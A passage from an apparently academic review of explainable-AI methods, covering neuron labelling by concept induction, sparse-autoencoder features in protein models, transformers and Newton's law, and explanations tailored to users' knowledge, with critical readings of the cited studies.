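3. People had already listed the objects in each photograph. A program matched the names of these objects to a hierarchy of about 2 million classes derived from Wikipedia. The network never received the lists.
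4. ECII, a reasoner developed by Sarker and Hitzler, looked for the description with the highest coverage, which is the share of examples it classifies correctly. It returned "cross walk", with a coverage of 0.994.
5. The researchers searched Google Images for "cross walk" and ran 186 of the results through the network. The neuron activated for 165 of them, or 88.7 percent, compared with 28.9 percent of the images found with other neurons' labels. They count a label as confirmed if the share is at least 80 percent.
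6. On 47 further crosswalk images, the neuron's mean activation was 4.17, compared with 0.67 for other images.

The new images are essential because coverage is a poor guide to whether a label is correct. It was above 0.96 for every neuron that activated at all. Neuron 60 received the label "paper towels and jar" with a coverage of 0.999, but none of the 87 new images of paper towels and jars activated it. Coverage is probably this high because strong activations are rare. If a neuron has 5 positive examples and 995 negative ones, a description that fits no image has a coverage of 0.995.

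### How many labels passed

Dalal, Rayan and colleagues (2024), in *On the Value of Labeled Data and Symbolic Methods*, compared concept induction with two other ways of labelling the same neurons. One, CLIP-Dissect, chooses labels from 20,000 common English words using CLIP, a model trained on images and text. For the other, they gave GPT-4 lists of the objects in the positive examples and in some of the negative ones, and asked what distinguished the positive ones. Of the 64 neurons, 14 never activated, which left 50 to label.

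| | Concept induction | CLIP-Dissect | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons with a confirmed label | 20 | 8 | 27 |
| Different labels among them | 19 | 5 | 14 |
| Confirmed neurons that also passed a significance test | 19 | 8 | 25 |

Dalal and colleagues conclude that concept induction did best, but GPT-4 labelled more neurons, and concept induction leads only in the number of different labels. Its labels name objects, whereas many of GPT-4's name scenes, such as "kitchen", which several neurons can share. Since the network was trained to recognise scenes, several of its neurons may respond to kitchens in general, so a more varied set of labels is not necessarily more accurate. GPT-4 is also an old model, and a current one would probably choose better labels.

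The criterion for confirmation also seems to have been weaker than the papers describe. According to both, a new image counts as activating a neuron if it produces at least 80 percent of the neuron's maximum activation. For neuron 1, 43 of the 47 further crosswalk images were counted as activating. If all 43 had reached the 80 percent threshold of 8.72, the mean activation would have been at least 7.98, but the published mean is 4.17. The published figures fit a criterion of any activation above zero.

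Some neurons meet this criterion for almost any image. Neuron 43, labelled "central reservation", activated for 95.5 percent of the images of central reservations, but also for 85.0 percent of the other images, so a label chosen at random would have had a good chance of being confirmed. The significance test gives some protection because it requires stronger activations for the label's own images than for the rest, but several very different labels can pass it for the same neuron. The table lists neurons for which all three methods produced a confirmed label, with the share of new images that activated each neuron.

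| Neuron | Concept induction | CLIP-Dissect | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | night table (90%) | dresser (95%) | bedroom (98%) |
| 18 | slope (92%) | dining (93%) | outdoor scenery (92%) |
| 43 | central reservation (96%) | highways (100%) | outdoor urban scene (91%) |
| 49 | footboard and chain (89%) | bedroom (96%) | bedroom (96%) |

All twelve labels also passed the significance test. The three for neuron 3 are easy to reconcile, because a photograph of a night table usually shows a bedroom, but the test can't determine whether the neuron responds to the table or the bedroom. For neuron 18, slopes and dining have no obvious connection.

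Sen Sarma, Akkamahadevi and Hitzler (2026), in *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN*, repeated the procedure with a different network and collection of photographs. They confirmed labels for 32 of 64 neurons, and 29 of these passed the significance test. Six of the 32 neurons share the label "snowy mountain", which is also one of the ten scenes the network was trained to recognise. Another neuron, labelled "broccoli and cheese", activated for 93.8 percent of the images found with those words and 39.0 percent of the others. Detecting broccoli would do little to help the network recognise kitchens, dining rooms or the other scenes it was trained on, so the neuron probably responds to something that many photographs of food share.

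Mistaken labels can carry over into later research. *Do CNNs Internally Represent Real and Fake Images Differently?* (2026) uses labels from concept induction to compare how neurons respond to real photographs and to images generated by Stable Diffusion. If a neuron labelled "bathtub" responds less to the generated images, the conclusion that those images lack something typical of bathtubs depends on the label being accurate.

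A network can also represent a concept without a dedicated neuron. Dalal and colleagues trained simple classifiers to detect a concept from the activations of all 64 neurons. One classifier recognised toasters with 97.4 percent accuracy, although the neuron labelled "dishcloth and toaster" activated for only 16.0 percent of its test images.

### Textures in place of objects

Lists of objects do not help when the images contain no objects. Networks that classify photographs of plants can often do better than chance on tiny patches that show mostly background. In one dataset, networks distinguished crops from weeds with 91 percent average accuracy on 20-by-20-pixel patches, where guessing would give 50 percent. Dalal, Das and Akkamahadevi (2026), in *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction*, investigated what the neurons respond to in such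 patches.

They described each patch by 338 measurements of its edges, textures and other visual properties, and divided the range of each measurement into intervals. A reasoner then searched for descriptions in these terms, such as a certain range of contrast. To count as validated, a description had to pass a significance test on new patches and make at least a medium-sized difference to the neuron's activation. Of the 48,013 descriptions they could test, 13,164 (27.4 percent) met this standard. But they had started with 105,000 combinations of a neuron and a family of measurements, and most of the others never produced a testable description. The validated descriptions amount to 12.5 percent of all the combinations.

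The validation rate averaged 40.2 percent in the middle layers and 12.0 percent in the deepest ones. This difference partly reflects how well the vocabulary suits each layer, since earlier layers tend to represent properties like edges and textures. It therefore doesn't show that deep layers are harder to interpret in general. The two most successful families, edges and a measure of striped textures, were also tested only in the middle layers, a choice based on a language model's output.

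A high rate did not coincide with strong reliance on the background either. The rate was highest for the sugarcane dataset, at 40.5 percent, where the networks relied on the background only moderately, and lowest for cassava, at 19.2 percent, where they relied on it heavily. Dalal, Das and Akkamahadevi acknowledge that their associations do not establish which properties cause the networks' decisions.

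### Protein features and curated databases

A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things, so many researchers first look for better units to label. One way to find them is to train a sparse autoencoder, a small additional network that learns to express a layer's activations as a combination of many directions, called features. Training penalises active features, so only a few are active for any one input, and each tends to respond to a narrower range of inputs than a neuron does.

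*InterPLM* (2024) applies this method to ESM-2, a language model trained on the amino acid sequences of proteins. The researchers ran 5 million protein sequences through the model and recorded the activations after each of its six layers. At each position in a protein, a layer produces 320 numbers, which the sparse autoencoder rewrites in terms of 10,240 features.

Nobody can inspect that many features by hand, but curators of large biological databases have marked the parts of proteins that bind metals, cross cell membranes or have other known roles. A program can compare these annotations with the positions where a feature is active. Suppose a feature is active at 50 positions, 40 of which lie in zinc-binding sites, and the database lists 80 zinc-binding positions in the same proteins. The feature's precision is then 40/50 = 0.8 and its recall is 40/80 = 0.5. The F1 score, which combines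 the two, is 0.62.

Such a score means little without controls. With 10,240 features and, say, 500 kinds of annotation, there are more than 5 million pairs, so some will match by chance. Researchers can guard against this by choosing the best pairs on one set of proteins and scoring them on another. Simple cues can also produce a match. Zinc often binds to the amino acid cysteine, so a feature that only detects cysteine would partly match zinc-binding sites, even if the model had learned nothing about zinc. To see how much of a match such cues can explain, researchers can score each amino acid as if it were a feature, or repeat the analysis on a network with random weights.

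The databases are also incomplete. If 10 of the feature's 50 positions lie outside the annotated sites, they count as errors, but some could be undiscovered binding sites, and only a laboratory experiment could distinguish these from real errors.

### Newton's law as a yardstick

A natural law is a more demanding test than a list of concepts because it specifies exactly which quantities matter and how they combine. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) used Newtonian mechanics as such a test. They trained a transformer, the kind of network behind most language models, on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions. It predicted the next position almost perfectly (R² above 0.9999, where 1 is a perfect fit). The researchers wanted to know whether it had also learned the mechanics behind the orbits.

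In Newtonian mechanics, a planet's future depends on the system's state, which consists of the masses and the relative positions and velocities. Vafa and colleagues reasoned that a model which had learned this would use the state when it had to learn something new from a few examples. They created 100 small datasets, each with a different quantity that depends on the state, and trained a separate copy of the model on each. For any two points on orbits, $x_i$ and $x_j$, they then measured how similar the copies' predictions were:

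$$I(x_i,x_j)=-\,\mathbb{E}_D\Bigl[\bigl(m_D(x_i)-m_D(x_j)\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

Here $m_D$ is the copy trained on dataset $D$, and $\mathbb{E}_D$ is the average over the datasets. The highest possible value is zero, which means that every copy made the same prediction for both points. The paper compares these values with those of an "oracle", a simple model that receives the true state. If the transformer relied on the state, its values would follow the oracle's. But it often made similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for similar ones.

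The researchers also trained the transformer to predict the gravitational force on each planet. They then used symbolic regression, a search for the formula that best fits a set of numbers, to find the law that its predictions followed. Newton's law is

$$F\propto\frac{m_1m_2}{r^2}$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses and $r$ is the distance. The search returned a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was $F\propto\cos(\cos(2.19\,m_1))$ and another was $F\propto\sin(r+8569.2+1/m_1)$. Three of the five did not include the distance at all, although doubling it should reduce the force to a quarter. With the oracle's predictions, the search found Newton's law every time.

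These formulas suggest that the predictions had no consistent relation to mass and distance. Symbolic regression always returns some formula, even for predictions that follow no simple rule, so these are probably not laws that the network uses.

The task was arguably unfair, because a planet's orbit is almost the same whatever its mass, so the positions reveal little about $m_1m_2$. Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem by including two true forces from each test system in the training data. They also trained a transformer on pairs of bodies with similar masses, and the search again found a wrong law, $F\propto m_1/e^r$. The comparison with the oracle is still somewhat uneven, since the oracle receives the state directly, while the transformer must infer it from positions.

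### Kepler's ellipses

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) trace the failure to how the transformer was built. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval its own code, which started out random. The network therefore had to learn that neighbouring intervals are close together in space. When Liu and colleagues used a weighted sum to recover the coordinates from the learned codes, the R² was only 0.86. A network that represents positions this imprecisely can hardly calculate distances, let alone forces.

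They trained new transformers that take the coordinates as ordinary numbers, and varied how many past positions the network receives as input. To find out what the networks represent, they used linear probes, which are weighted sums of activations fitted to reproduce a known quantity. The table gives the approximate R² for the force and for the measurements of the orbit's ellipse.

| Positions visible to the network | Force | Ellipse |
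|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 0.9 | 0.998 |

With 100 positions, the network seems to fit an ellipse to the past orbit and continue along it, much as Johannes Kepler described the planets' paths before Newton explained them. With only two, it represents the force. A standard approximation of Newton's equation shows why:

$$r_{t+1}\approx 2r_t-r_{t-1}+a(r_t)\,\Delta t^2$$

Here $r_t$ is the planet's position at step $t$, $\Delta t$ is the time between steps, and $a$ is the acceleration due to gravity. The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last one bends it towards the sun. A network that sees only two positions has to calculate something like $a$ to make a good prediction, so in this experiment it can hardly avoid representing the force. The task was easier than the original one because every simulated sun had the same mass, so the network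 didn't have to learn how mass affects the force.

The networks given more positions also predicted the orbits more accurately. Training rewards accurate predictions, so it doesn't favor Newton's account in a network with a long memory. Ellipses also describe these orbits correctly. The original transformer may therefore have learned something systematic even though it failed on Newton's law. It may have relied partly on ellipses, but Liu and colleagues demonstrated such reliance only in their own networks.

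Liu and colleagues used a linear probe, which shows whether a quantity can be read from the activations, whereas Vafa and colleagues tested whether the model uses the state when it learns a new task. Liu and colleagues did not report whether their two-position network would pass Vafa and colleagues' test.

### Interventions and missing words

All these matches are correlations. To test whether a crosswalk neuron contributes to the network's decisions, a researcher can set its activation to zero and check whether the network recognises fewer streets. This would not show that "crosswalk" is the right label. To test the label, the researcher would have to edit the crosswalks out of the photographs, leave the streets as they are, and check whether the activation falls. OCCAM edits images in this way, but it measures the effect on the prediction, not on a neuron.

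The planetary networks allow a more precise test, because Newton's law predicts the size of the effect. If a direction in the network represents the force, doubling the value along that direction should double the bend in the next step of the predicted orbit. A probe with an R² of 0.999 makes that result plausible but does not establish it.

Someone must think of a description before an intervention can test it. Vafa and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a candidate to test against, and Liu and colleagues say the same of linear probes. When the obvious candidate fails, researchers can sometimes guess a better one. Vafa and colleagues also studied networks trained on move sequences from the board game Othello. These networks nearly always chose legal moves but did poorly on a test of whether they relied on the position of the pieces. Their reconstructions of the board were often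 wrong but allowed exactly the same next moves as the real board. The researchers then ran a further test and found that the networks tend to treat boards with the same legal moves as alike.

In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, Vafa hopes that tests with known answers will show which models to trust where "we don't really know what the truth is". This assumes that success in one field carries over to another. A model that has learned Newton's law may still rely on shortcuts when it predicts how proteins fold, and there may be no established law to reveal those shortcuts.

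Concept induction can also use only some of its 2 million classes, because a description must be built from objects that people have listed in the photographs, or from broader classes that contain them. When no suitable class is available, the reasoner still returns the best description it can find. In the study of plant images, when the reasoner was used to describe neurons with a family of shape measurements, all 7,759 runs that produced an answer returned "Thing", a class that includes everything. In the original network, concept induction gave no confirmed label to 30 of the 50 active neurons. Some of them may respond to a pattern that people have no word for, but the method can't distinguish these from neurons that respond to nothing in particular.

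## Fitting explanations to the recipient's requirements and knowledge

An explanation can describe a model correctly and still be useless to the person who receives it. A patient may learn that her predicted risk of diabetes would fall if her blood sugar were lower, without having any idea what her blood sugar is or how to lower it. To avoid this, an explainer needs information about the recipient. Researchers often call all such information "user knowledge", but the phrase covers three different things:

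- **What the person can or will change.** The patient may have a bad knee that rules out running.
- **Which terms she understands.** She may know her weight but not what a gram of carbohydrate looks like on a plate.
- **What she already believes about the domain.** She may think that only overweight people get diabetes.

An explainer that confuses what a person understands with what they can change will make mistakes. A patient with a bad knee understands the word "running", but familiar wording doesn't help her act on advice to run. Someone who has never heard of a blood value may still be able to lower it, so treating every unfamiliar feature as unchangeable would hide a useful option.

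### A cost for unfamiliar terms

For vocabulary and beliefs, Jeyasothy, Laugel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Prior Knowledge in Post-hoc Explanations*, propose a general framework. A program chooses the explanation $e$ that minimises

$$\mathrm{agg}\bigl(\mathrm{penalty}_x(e),\ \mathrm{incompatibility}_x(e,E)\bigr)$$

Here $x$ is the instance and $E$ is what the user knows. The penalty measures the explanation's quality in the usual way, and lower is better. For a contrastive example, it is the distance from the original instance, and for a surrogate model, it is how poorly the surrogate approximates the black box. The incompatibility measures how poorly the explanation fits the user's knowledge.

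The function agg combines the two. If it takes the larger value, an explanation has to do well on both. If it takes the smaller value, doing well on one is enough. A weighted sum lets a good score on one make up for a poor score on the other.

Jeyasothy and colleagues use a weighted sum in KICE, their method for contrastive examples. $E$ is a list of features that the person knows, and $\bar E$ contains all the others. Among the instances that receive the other decision, KICE looks for the one with the lowest cost:

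$$\|x-e\|^2+\lambda\,\|x-e\|^2_{\bar E}$$

The first term sums the squared changes in all features, and the second sums only those in unfamiliar features. A change to an unfamiliar feature therefore adds $1+\lambda$ times as much to the total as an equal change to a familiar one.

In the paper's example, a diabetes patient knows about exercise and weight but not about blood sugar or carbohydrates. Suppose a model predicts low risk for three altered versions of this patient, with all changes converted to a common scale. The table shows the cost of each version, with the lowest in bold.

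| Changes | λ = 0 | λ = 1 | λ = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| blood sugar by 1, carbohydrates by 1 | **2** | 4 | 42 |
| exercise by 1.5, blood sugar by 0.5 | 2.5 | **2.75** | 7.5 |
| exercise by 2, weight by 1 | 5 | 5 | **5** |

With no weight on familiarity, the program returns the nearest example, which the patient cannot understand. With a weight of 1, it allows a small change in blood sugar. With a weight of 20, it uses only terms the patient knows, but the total change is larger.

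A developer could instead exclude unfamiliar features altogether, but the search may then find no example. In tests on three datasets, this happened for 20, 0 and 11 percent of instances. For the remaining instances in the third dataset, which concerns breast cancer, the nearest examples had an average squared distance of 8.82, of which 7.27 came from unfamiliar features. KICE raised the total to 10.74, but only 1.25 of that came from unfamiliar features. Using familiar features alone raised the total to 22.42.

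No real users took part. The researchers took the "familiar" features from a small decision tree trained on the same data, so they help predict the outcome. A real patient's vocabulary may have little to do with the features the model uses, and avoiding unfamiliar terms could then worsen the explanations much more.

KICE also doesn't translate anything. It replaces one example with another, so a patient told to exercise more does not learn that the model uses her blood sugar. If she needs to know that, someone has to explain the term to her.

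### Agreement or new information

Sometimes an explanation is more useful if it avoids what the person already knows. For a surrogate model that uses the features $A_e$, Jeyasothy and colleagues offer two opposite measures of incompatibility:

$$|A_e\cap\bar E|\qquad\text{or}\qquad|A_e\cap E|$$

The left measure counts unfamiliar features, so minimising it favours agreement with what the user knows. The right measure counts familiar features, so minimising it favours new information. Suppose a loan officer knows how income and job affect the bank's decisions, and a surrogate uses income and existing debt. The left measure penalises the surrogate for using debt, and the right measure penalises it for using income.

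Jeyasothy and colleagues suggest that familiar language can increase people's confidence in an explanation, while complementary information adds to their knowledge. Gärdenfors's example of the asbestos worker supports including complementary information, because it shows that an explanation should supply what its recipient lacks. But an explanation can safely omit familiar information only if the recipient will fill it in. If the applicant's low income decided the case, a loan officer who hears only about the debt may conclude that the income was adequate.

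Both measures count features, so they assess an explanation's vocabulary. Checking an explanation against a belief, such as "a smaller loan is always easier to get", would require comparing the direction or size of an effect. The framework allows this because $E$ can stand for any kind of knowledge, but KICE does not make this comparison.

### Asking people what they prefer

The simplest way to find out what a person can change is to let her state her limits. ReasonX, for example, accepts them as linear constraints. This works well for a firm requirement, such as a loan of at least 10,000, but less well for preferences, because few people can say how many months of extra study would be as bad as borrowing 1,000 less.

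The bank's data cannot show which changes would be hard for a particular applicant. *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* (De Toni, Viappiani and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of an applicant who is told to cut her monthly spending when most of it pays for treating a recent illness. The paper's program, PEAR, learns a person's preferences through questions that each show her two to four complete plans and ask which she would choose.

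PEAR scores how difficult each change is for the applicant, in the simplest case by multiplying the size of the change by a personal weight. It starts with a probability distribution over the possible weights and updates it after every answer. Suppose plan A requires a higher income and has a difficulty of 4 for any applicant, while plan B requires a smaller loan. PEAR initially gives equal probability to B having a difficulty of 3 for this applicant, because she could manage with less, or 9, because she needs the full amount. If she chooses A, PEAR raises the probability that B's difficulty is 9.

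If people always chose the lower-cost plan, her answer would prove that B costs her 9. PEAR can also allow for careless answers by assuming that the probability of choosing a plan with cost $C$ is proportional to $e^{-C}$. Someone for whom B costs 3 would then still choose A 27 percent of the time, compared with 99 percent for someone for whom it costs 9. Her choice of A therefore raises the probability that B costs her 9 from 50 to 79 percent, and another question can raise it further. PEAR favours sets of plans from which people with different preferences would choose differently, because their answers are then more informative.

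The full cost formula also lets one feature affect how hard it is to change another:

$$C=w_k\,|s'_k-s_k|+\sum_j w_{jk}\,s_j$$

The first part is the simple cost of changing feature $k$ from $s_k$ to $s'_k$, and the sum covers related features $j$, since a degree, for example, can make it easier to get a better job. The order of the steps therefore matters, and in a small example from the paper, the same two changes cost 3.5 in one order and 2.5 in the other. This formula predicts only that a raise will take less effort after the degree, whereas the causal models in an earlier section can predict that the degree will raise the applicant's salary.

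De Toni and colleagues tested PEAR on simulated applicants and compared its plans with the best plans possible if the applicants' preferences were fully known. With ten questions, two plans per question and imperfect answers, PEAR removed 60 percent of the avoidable effort on Adult Income and 55 percent on a credit dataset. With four plans per question and perfect answers, the figures were about 91 and 85 percent. The simulated preferences came from the same kind of distribution that PEAR assumes, so real people's preferences would probably be harder to learn.

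In *Exploiting Preference Elicitation in Interactive and User-centered Algorithmic Recourse*, Esfahani, De Toni and colleagues (2024) tested a related approach in a pilot study. Their interface shows one plan at a time and asks how good it is and how achievable each change would be. Twelve university students played rejected loan applicants, using both this interface and a freer one that let them adjust any feature. Their ratings of the two showed no statistically significant differences. In interviews, several said they enjoyed having more plans and more control in the freer version, though some found it slow or confusing. The paper also reports correlations between ratings and time spent, but one is printed as 2.6, which is impossible, and twelve people are too few for the others to mean much.

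### Adjusting a plan with GAM Coach

The freer interface imitated GAM Coach, a tool that Wang, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2023) designed for people without technical training. The tool explains generalised additive models, which give each feature value a score and add up the scores, with extra scores for some pairs of features. This simple structure lets a solver find the nearest plan exactly, usually within a few seconds in a web browser.

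GAM Coach first shows five standard plans. The user can then set an acceptable range for any feature, limit how many features may change, and rate how hard each change would be. The ratings multiply the distance, so a "very easy" change counts a tenth as much as normal and a "very hard" one counts ten times as much. The search excludes any change rated "impossible".

In the paper's example, an applicant named Eve asks for 15,000 dollars, and one plan would cut the loan to 9,000. She sets a minimum of 12,000 and asks for at most two changes. She is about to move into a home she has bought, which the bank's records could not have shown, so she marks a change from renting to a mortgage as very easy. One of the new plans combines the mortgage with a loan only about 200 dollars smaller.

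Wang and colleagues asked crowdworkers to imagine being refused a loan and to use the tool until they found a plan they liked. Of the 41 whose answers were analysed, 33 chose plans that reflected their own settings and eight chose standard ones. Six of the chosen plans had the loan amount marked as very easy to change and nine had it marked as impossible to change, so no single default would have suited everyone.

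The preference for tailored plans is weaker evidence than it looks. A typical participant saw about 15 plans, ten of them tailored, so picking at random would have produced a tailored plan about two times in three. There was no control group, and nobody had to carry out a plan. The settings also took some practice, since 88 percent of participants who set a range changed it again immediately. One participant still wasn't sure what credit utilisation meant after reading the tooltip that explained it.

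### When requirements change

People often discover a requirement only when a plan violates it. GAM Coach then solves the problem again from the beginning. *UGCE* (Fragkathoulas and Pitoura, 2025) aims to save time by reusing earlier work. Its program keeps a population of candidate examples, which it alters and recombines over several generations. When the user adds a constraint, the program repairs the candidates that violate it, leaves the others alone and continues the search.

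The table compares this with starting again. The times are for all the people in each dataset together.

| Dataset | Success, restarting | Success, repairing | Time, restarting | Time, repairing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit | 98.8% | 95.4% | 22 s | 18 s |
| COMPAS | 93.1% | 47.9% | 39 s | 29 s |
| Adult Income | 99.6% | 79.6% | 4.2 min | 2.7 min |
| Adult, California (2023) | 99.99% | 57.4% | 58 min | 22 min |

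Repairing is faster but often fails. Fragkathoulas and Pitoura attribute the failures to the search getting stuck near its old solutions. But in another of their tests, where they added three different types of constraint one after another, repairing succeeded for at least 93 percent of people in the COMPAS dataset, although it took over three minutes.

The last dataset covers about 20,000 people, so restarting took less than 0.2 seconds per person, and repairing saved about a tenth of a second. A single applicant would not notice that saving, but a failed repair would leave her without an answer. A program could avoid this by repairing first and restarting whenever the repair fails. The experiments used fixed lists of constraints, so they don't show how real people revise their requirements.

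### Explanations for different kinds of reader

Language models make it easy to rewrite an explanation for a particular audience. *Mind the Prompt* (Vázquez, Evangelidis and colleagues, 2026) presents COMPASS (unrelated to the COMPAS dataset), which explains work plans for teams of robots and people, for instance on a building site. It has three user profiles: AI experts, experts in finance or administration, and non-experts. For each user it chooses a level of detail, a tone and a format, and a language model writes the text.

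COMPASS learns from whether people accept its explanations. It estimates the acceptance rate of each option as

$$\frac{\text{accepted}+1}{\text{accepted}+\text{rejected}+2}$$

In one scenario, AI experts had accepted 29 explanations written as paragraphs and rejected eight, an acceptance rate of 77 percent. After more feedback, the totals were 34 accepted and 57 rejected, the rate fell to 38 percent, and COMPASS switched to step-by-step lists. COMPASS also takes the user's attention and understanding into account, but assumes that another program can estimate them.

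Vázquez and colleagues tested whether the tailoring was visible by asking five computer scientists to guess which of three reader profiles each of 72 explanations was written for. The participants were right 49.8 percent of the time for a construction scenario and 62.4 percent for a farming one, compared with 33.3 percent expected by chance. Explanations for non-experts were the hardest to recognise, at 36.7 percent for construction and 23.3 percent for farming. The 72 texts covered every combination of profile, detail, tone and format, so half of those meant for non-experts had a formal, technical tone. The test therefore shows little about the combinations that COMPASS would choose.

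Recognising the audience also does not guarantee that an explanation will help them. In a separate study, 32 people rated an explanation, chose the detail, tone and format they preferred, and then rated a new version. Across both scenarios, 85 of the 192 ratings rose, 53 fell and 54 stayed the same. The gain is modest given that people were rating properties they had just asked for.

### Confirmed errors and concealed reasons

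A program that favors explanations that agree with the recipient's beliefs may confirm a mistaken one. Suppose a loan applicant believes that only income and job affect the bank's decisions. One surrogate tree disagrees with the bank's model in 5 percent of cases but uses two features she would not expect. Another disagrees in 20 percent of cases and uses only income and job. If a tree's penalty is its disagreement rate plus 0.1 for each unexpected feature, the first tree's penalty is 0.25 and the second's is 0.20. The program therefore chooses the second tree, which disagrees with the model four times as often and makes the applicant's belief seem correct.

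KICE cannot go wrong in quite this way, because every example it returns receives the other decision, but it can still mislead by leaving something out. If the unfamiliar feature is a score calculated from the applicant's postcode, an example that changes only her income is true but hides something she might want to challenge. Limits that users set themselves can have the same effect, as the constraint on age did in Karimi and colleagues' experiment.

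Learning from which explanations people accept adds another risk. COMPASS uses this method only to adapt the presentation, but a developer could also use it to select reasons. If applicants accepted explanations about income more readily than explanations about postcodes, the program would learn to leave out the postcode.

Several safeguards follow from how these methods work. A developer can set a minimum fidelity and use the recipient's knowledge only to choose among the explanations that meet it. The program can show the unadapted explanation next to the adapted one, or at least list the features that the adapted one omits. It can also apply a person's limits to the advice while still reporting all the main reasons for the decision.

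Letting people test the model themselves also helps. In the GAM Coach study, 32 of the 41 participants tried out hypothetical values, and seven reported plans that made no sense to them. Under one plan, the applicant would have secured the loan by asking for 13 dollars more. A filter that removed everything contrary to users' expectations would have hidden the odd model behaviour that such plans expose.

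GAM Coach can also issue a receipt, an idea from Wachter and colleagues. The receipt records the time, the applicant's data, the plans she saved and a digital fingerprint of the model, and the bank signs it electronically. The applicant can then prove what the bank told her, even if the bank later replaces the model.

European law sets a minimum for what people must be told about automated decisions. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on the case of a woman refused a mobile phone contract for 10 euros a month after an automated credit assessment. According to the Advocate General's opinion, published by BAILII, the information she received showed a particularly high credit rating, although she had been assessed as unable to pay even that amount. The court held that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied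 to her data. The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that the explanation must enable her to understand and challenge the decision. Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access* points out that a complex formula is not enough because it is not concise and intelligible. If the company claims that the information is a trade secret, an authority or court must weigh the competing interests, according to MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025). The ruling supports putting an explanation into terms the recipient understands, as long as it describes the procedure that produced the decision.

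## Whether background knowledge improves explanations for users

State and colleagues write that using background knowledge to compute an explanation "has the potential to significantly improve its quality". They cite two works in support, neither of which includes an experiment with users. State's 2021 paper is a research proposal. Its example of the 45-year-old applicant shows that an explanation can recommend something impossible, but State did not test how people respond to such advice. The survey by Beckh and colleagues classifies existing methods by where they incorporate knowledge. State and colleagues evaluate ReasonX with worked examples and computed measures, and leave user studies to future work.

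Some improvements can be shown without a user study. For example, a constraint on age keeps ReasonX from generating suggestions that would require a person to become younger, and mined rules shortened many of the sufficient reasons that Yu and colleagues computed. But experiments are needed to show whether people understand such explanations better or make better decisions with them. In 2023, Confalonieri and Guizzardi still listed evaluating people's understanding of ontology-based explanations as an open challenge for the field.

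### What a fair test needs

To test whether background knowledge improves explanations of refused loans, for example, researchers should explain the same model to all participants and give them the same task, such as choosing what an applicant should change. One group would get explanations that use the knowledge, and another would get the same kind of explanations without it. The two versions should be about equally long and equally well laid out.

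Many studies instead compare an explanation with no explanation, which doesn't show what background knowledge adds. For example, people might choose a workable change 60 percent of the time without an explanation, 70 percent with an ordinary one and 72 percent with one that uses background knowledge. A study without the group given ordinary explanations would report a gain of 12 points, although background knowledge contributed only two.

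The researchers also need to measure users' performance and check their answers against the model that made the decisions, because someone can read a surrogate tree perfectly and still be wrong about that model. Ratings are also useful because people may ignore an explanation they dislike, but a high rating does not show that anyone learned anything.

### Knowledge inside the explanation

Confalonieri and colleagues came closest to this design when they tested Trepan Reloaded, which uses an ontology to favour general concepts in a surrogate tree. They built trees of three sizes for loans and heart disease, each with and without the ontology. Each of the 63 participants worked with the trees for either loans or heart disease and did not know which trees used the ontology.

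Participants first classified cases and judged statements, such as the claim that a woman's level of education could affect her result. They also had to find an action that would change an unfavourable decision. Each arrow in the table goes from the figure for trees without the ontology to the figure for trees with it.

| Task | Correct answers | Average time | Ease of understanding, 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
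| Classify a case | 87 → 94% | 43 → 24 s | 4.06 → 4.50 |
| Judge a statement | 78 → 90% | 28 → 21 s | 3.83 → 4.20 |
| Find an action | 49 → 67% | 117 → 58 s | not rated |

These gains are substantial. Mistakes fell by about half in the first two tasks, and the ratings rose by roughly 0.5 and 0.4 standard deviations. The benefit remained after the researchers controlled for tree complexity, so it did not come only from the new trees being slightly simpler. In the task of finding an action, however, their statistical model showed better accuracy only for loans.

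The study scored people's answers against the tree, which disagreed with the neural network in about a tenth of cases. This disagreement matters little for classifying cases. If people's mistakes are independent of the tree's, they would predict the network's decision about 80 percent of the time with the ordinary trees and 86 percent with the new ones.

It matters more for questions about which features count, because the new loan trees could not include education. That omission makes these questions easier to answer, but a participant could score a point by concluding from the tree that education had no effect, even if the network did use education.

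The study also used only six pairs of trees, so testing more participants on them would not show whether the benefit extends to other trees. The participants were students, friends and acquaintances of the researchers, and 28 of the 63 had a PhD. People with less education might benefit more from simpler trees, or they might struggle with both kinds.

*Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer* (Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer, 2022) reports an experiment in which novices played a game set in an invented world and received contrastive examples showing how they could have done better. One group got the closest examples, while the other got examples that also had to be plausible. The group with the closest examples learned more, and the groups did not differ in how they rated the experience in a survey after the game.

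This comparison of two kinds of contrastive example is fair, but it tests background knowledge only indirectly. The program measured plausibility by resemblance to the data, using no outside facts. The players could not have known anything about the invented world either, so an implausible example would not have seemed absurd to them in the way that advice to become five years younger would to a loan applicant.

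The result still shows a drawback of restricting examples. The closest example usually changes less, which makes it easier to see what affects the model's output. A restriction can lead to a more distant example, with added changes that have little to do with the decision. This fits State's view that someone examining a model needs few constraints.

Doctor XAI, which uses an ontology to explain predictions about patients, has also had a user study. In *Understanding the Impact of Explanations on Advice-Taking*, Panigutti, Beretta and colleagues (2022) gave healthcare workers advice from a program, with or without an explanation. They measured how far the advice moved people's estimates:

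$$\text{weight of advice}=\frac{\text{final estimate}-\text{first estimate}}{\text{advice}-\text{first estimate}}$$

If a nurse first estimates a patient's risk at 30 percent, the program estimates 70 percent and the nurse then settles on 50, the nurse has moved 20 of the 40 points toward the program's estimate, so the weight of the advice is 20/40 = 0.5. Advice had more weight when it came with an explanation. But the study compared an explanation with no explanation, so it does not isolate the effect of the ontology. That would require a third group, given explanations from a version of Doctor XAI that ignores how diagnoses are related.

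Also, giving advice more weight is an improvement only if the advice is good. An explanation that made a wrong prediction more persuasive would score just as well on this measure.

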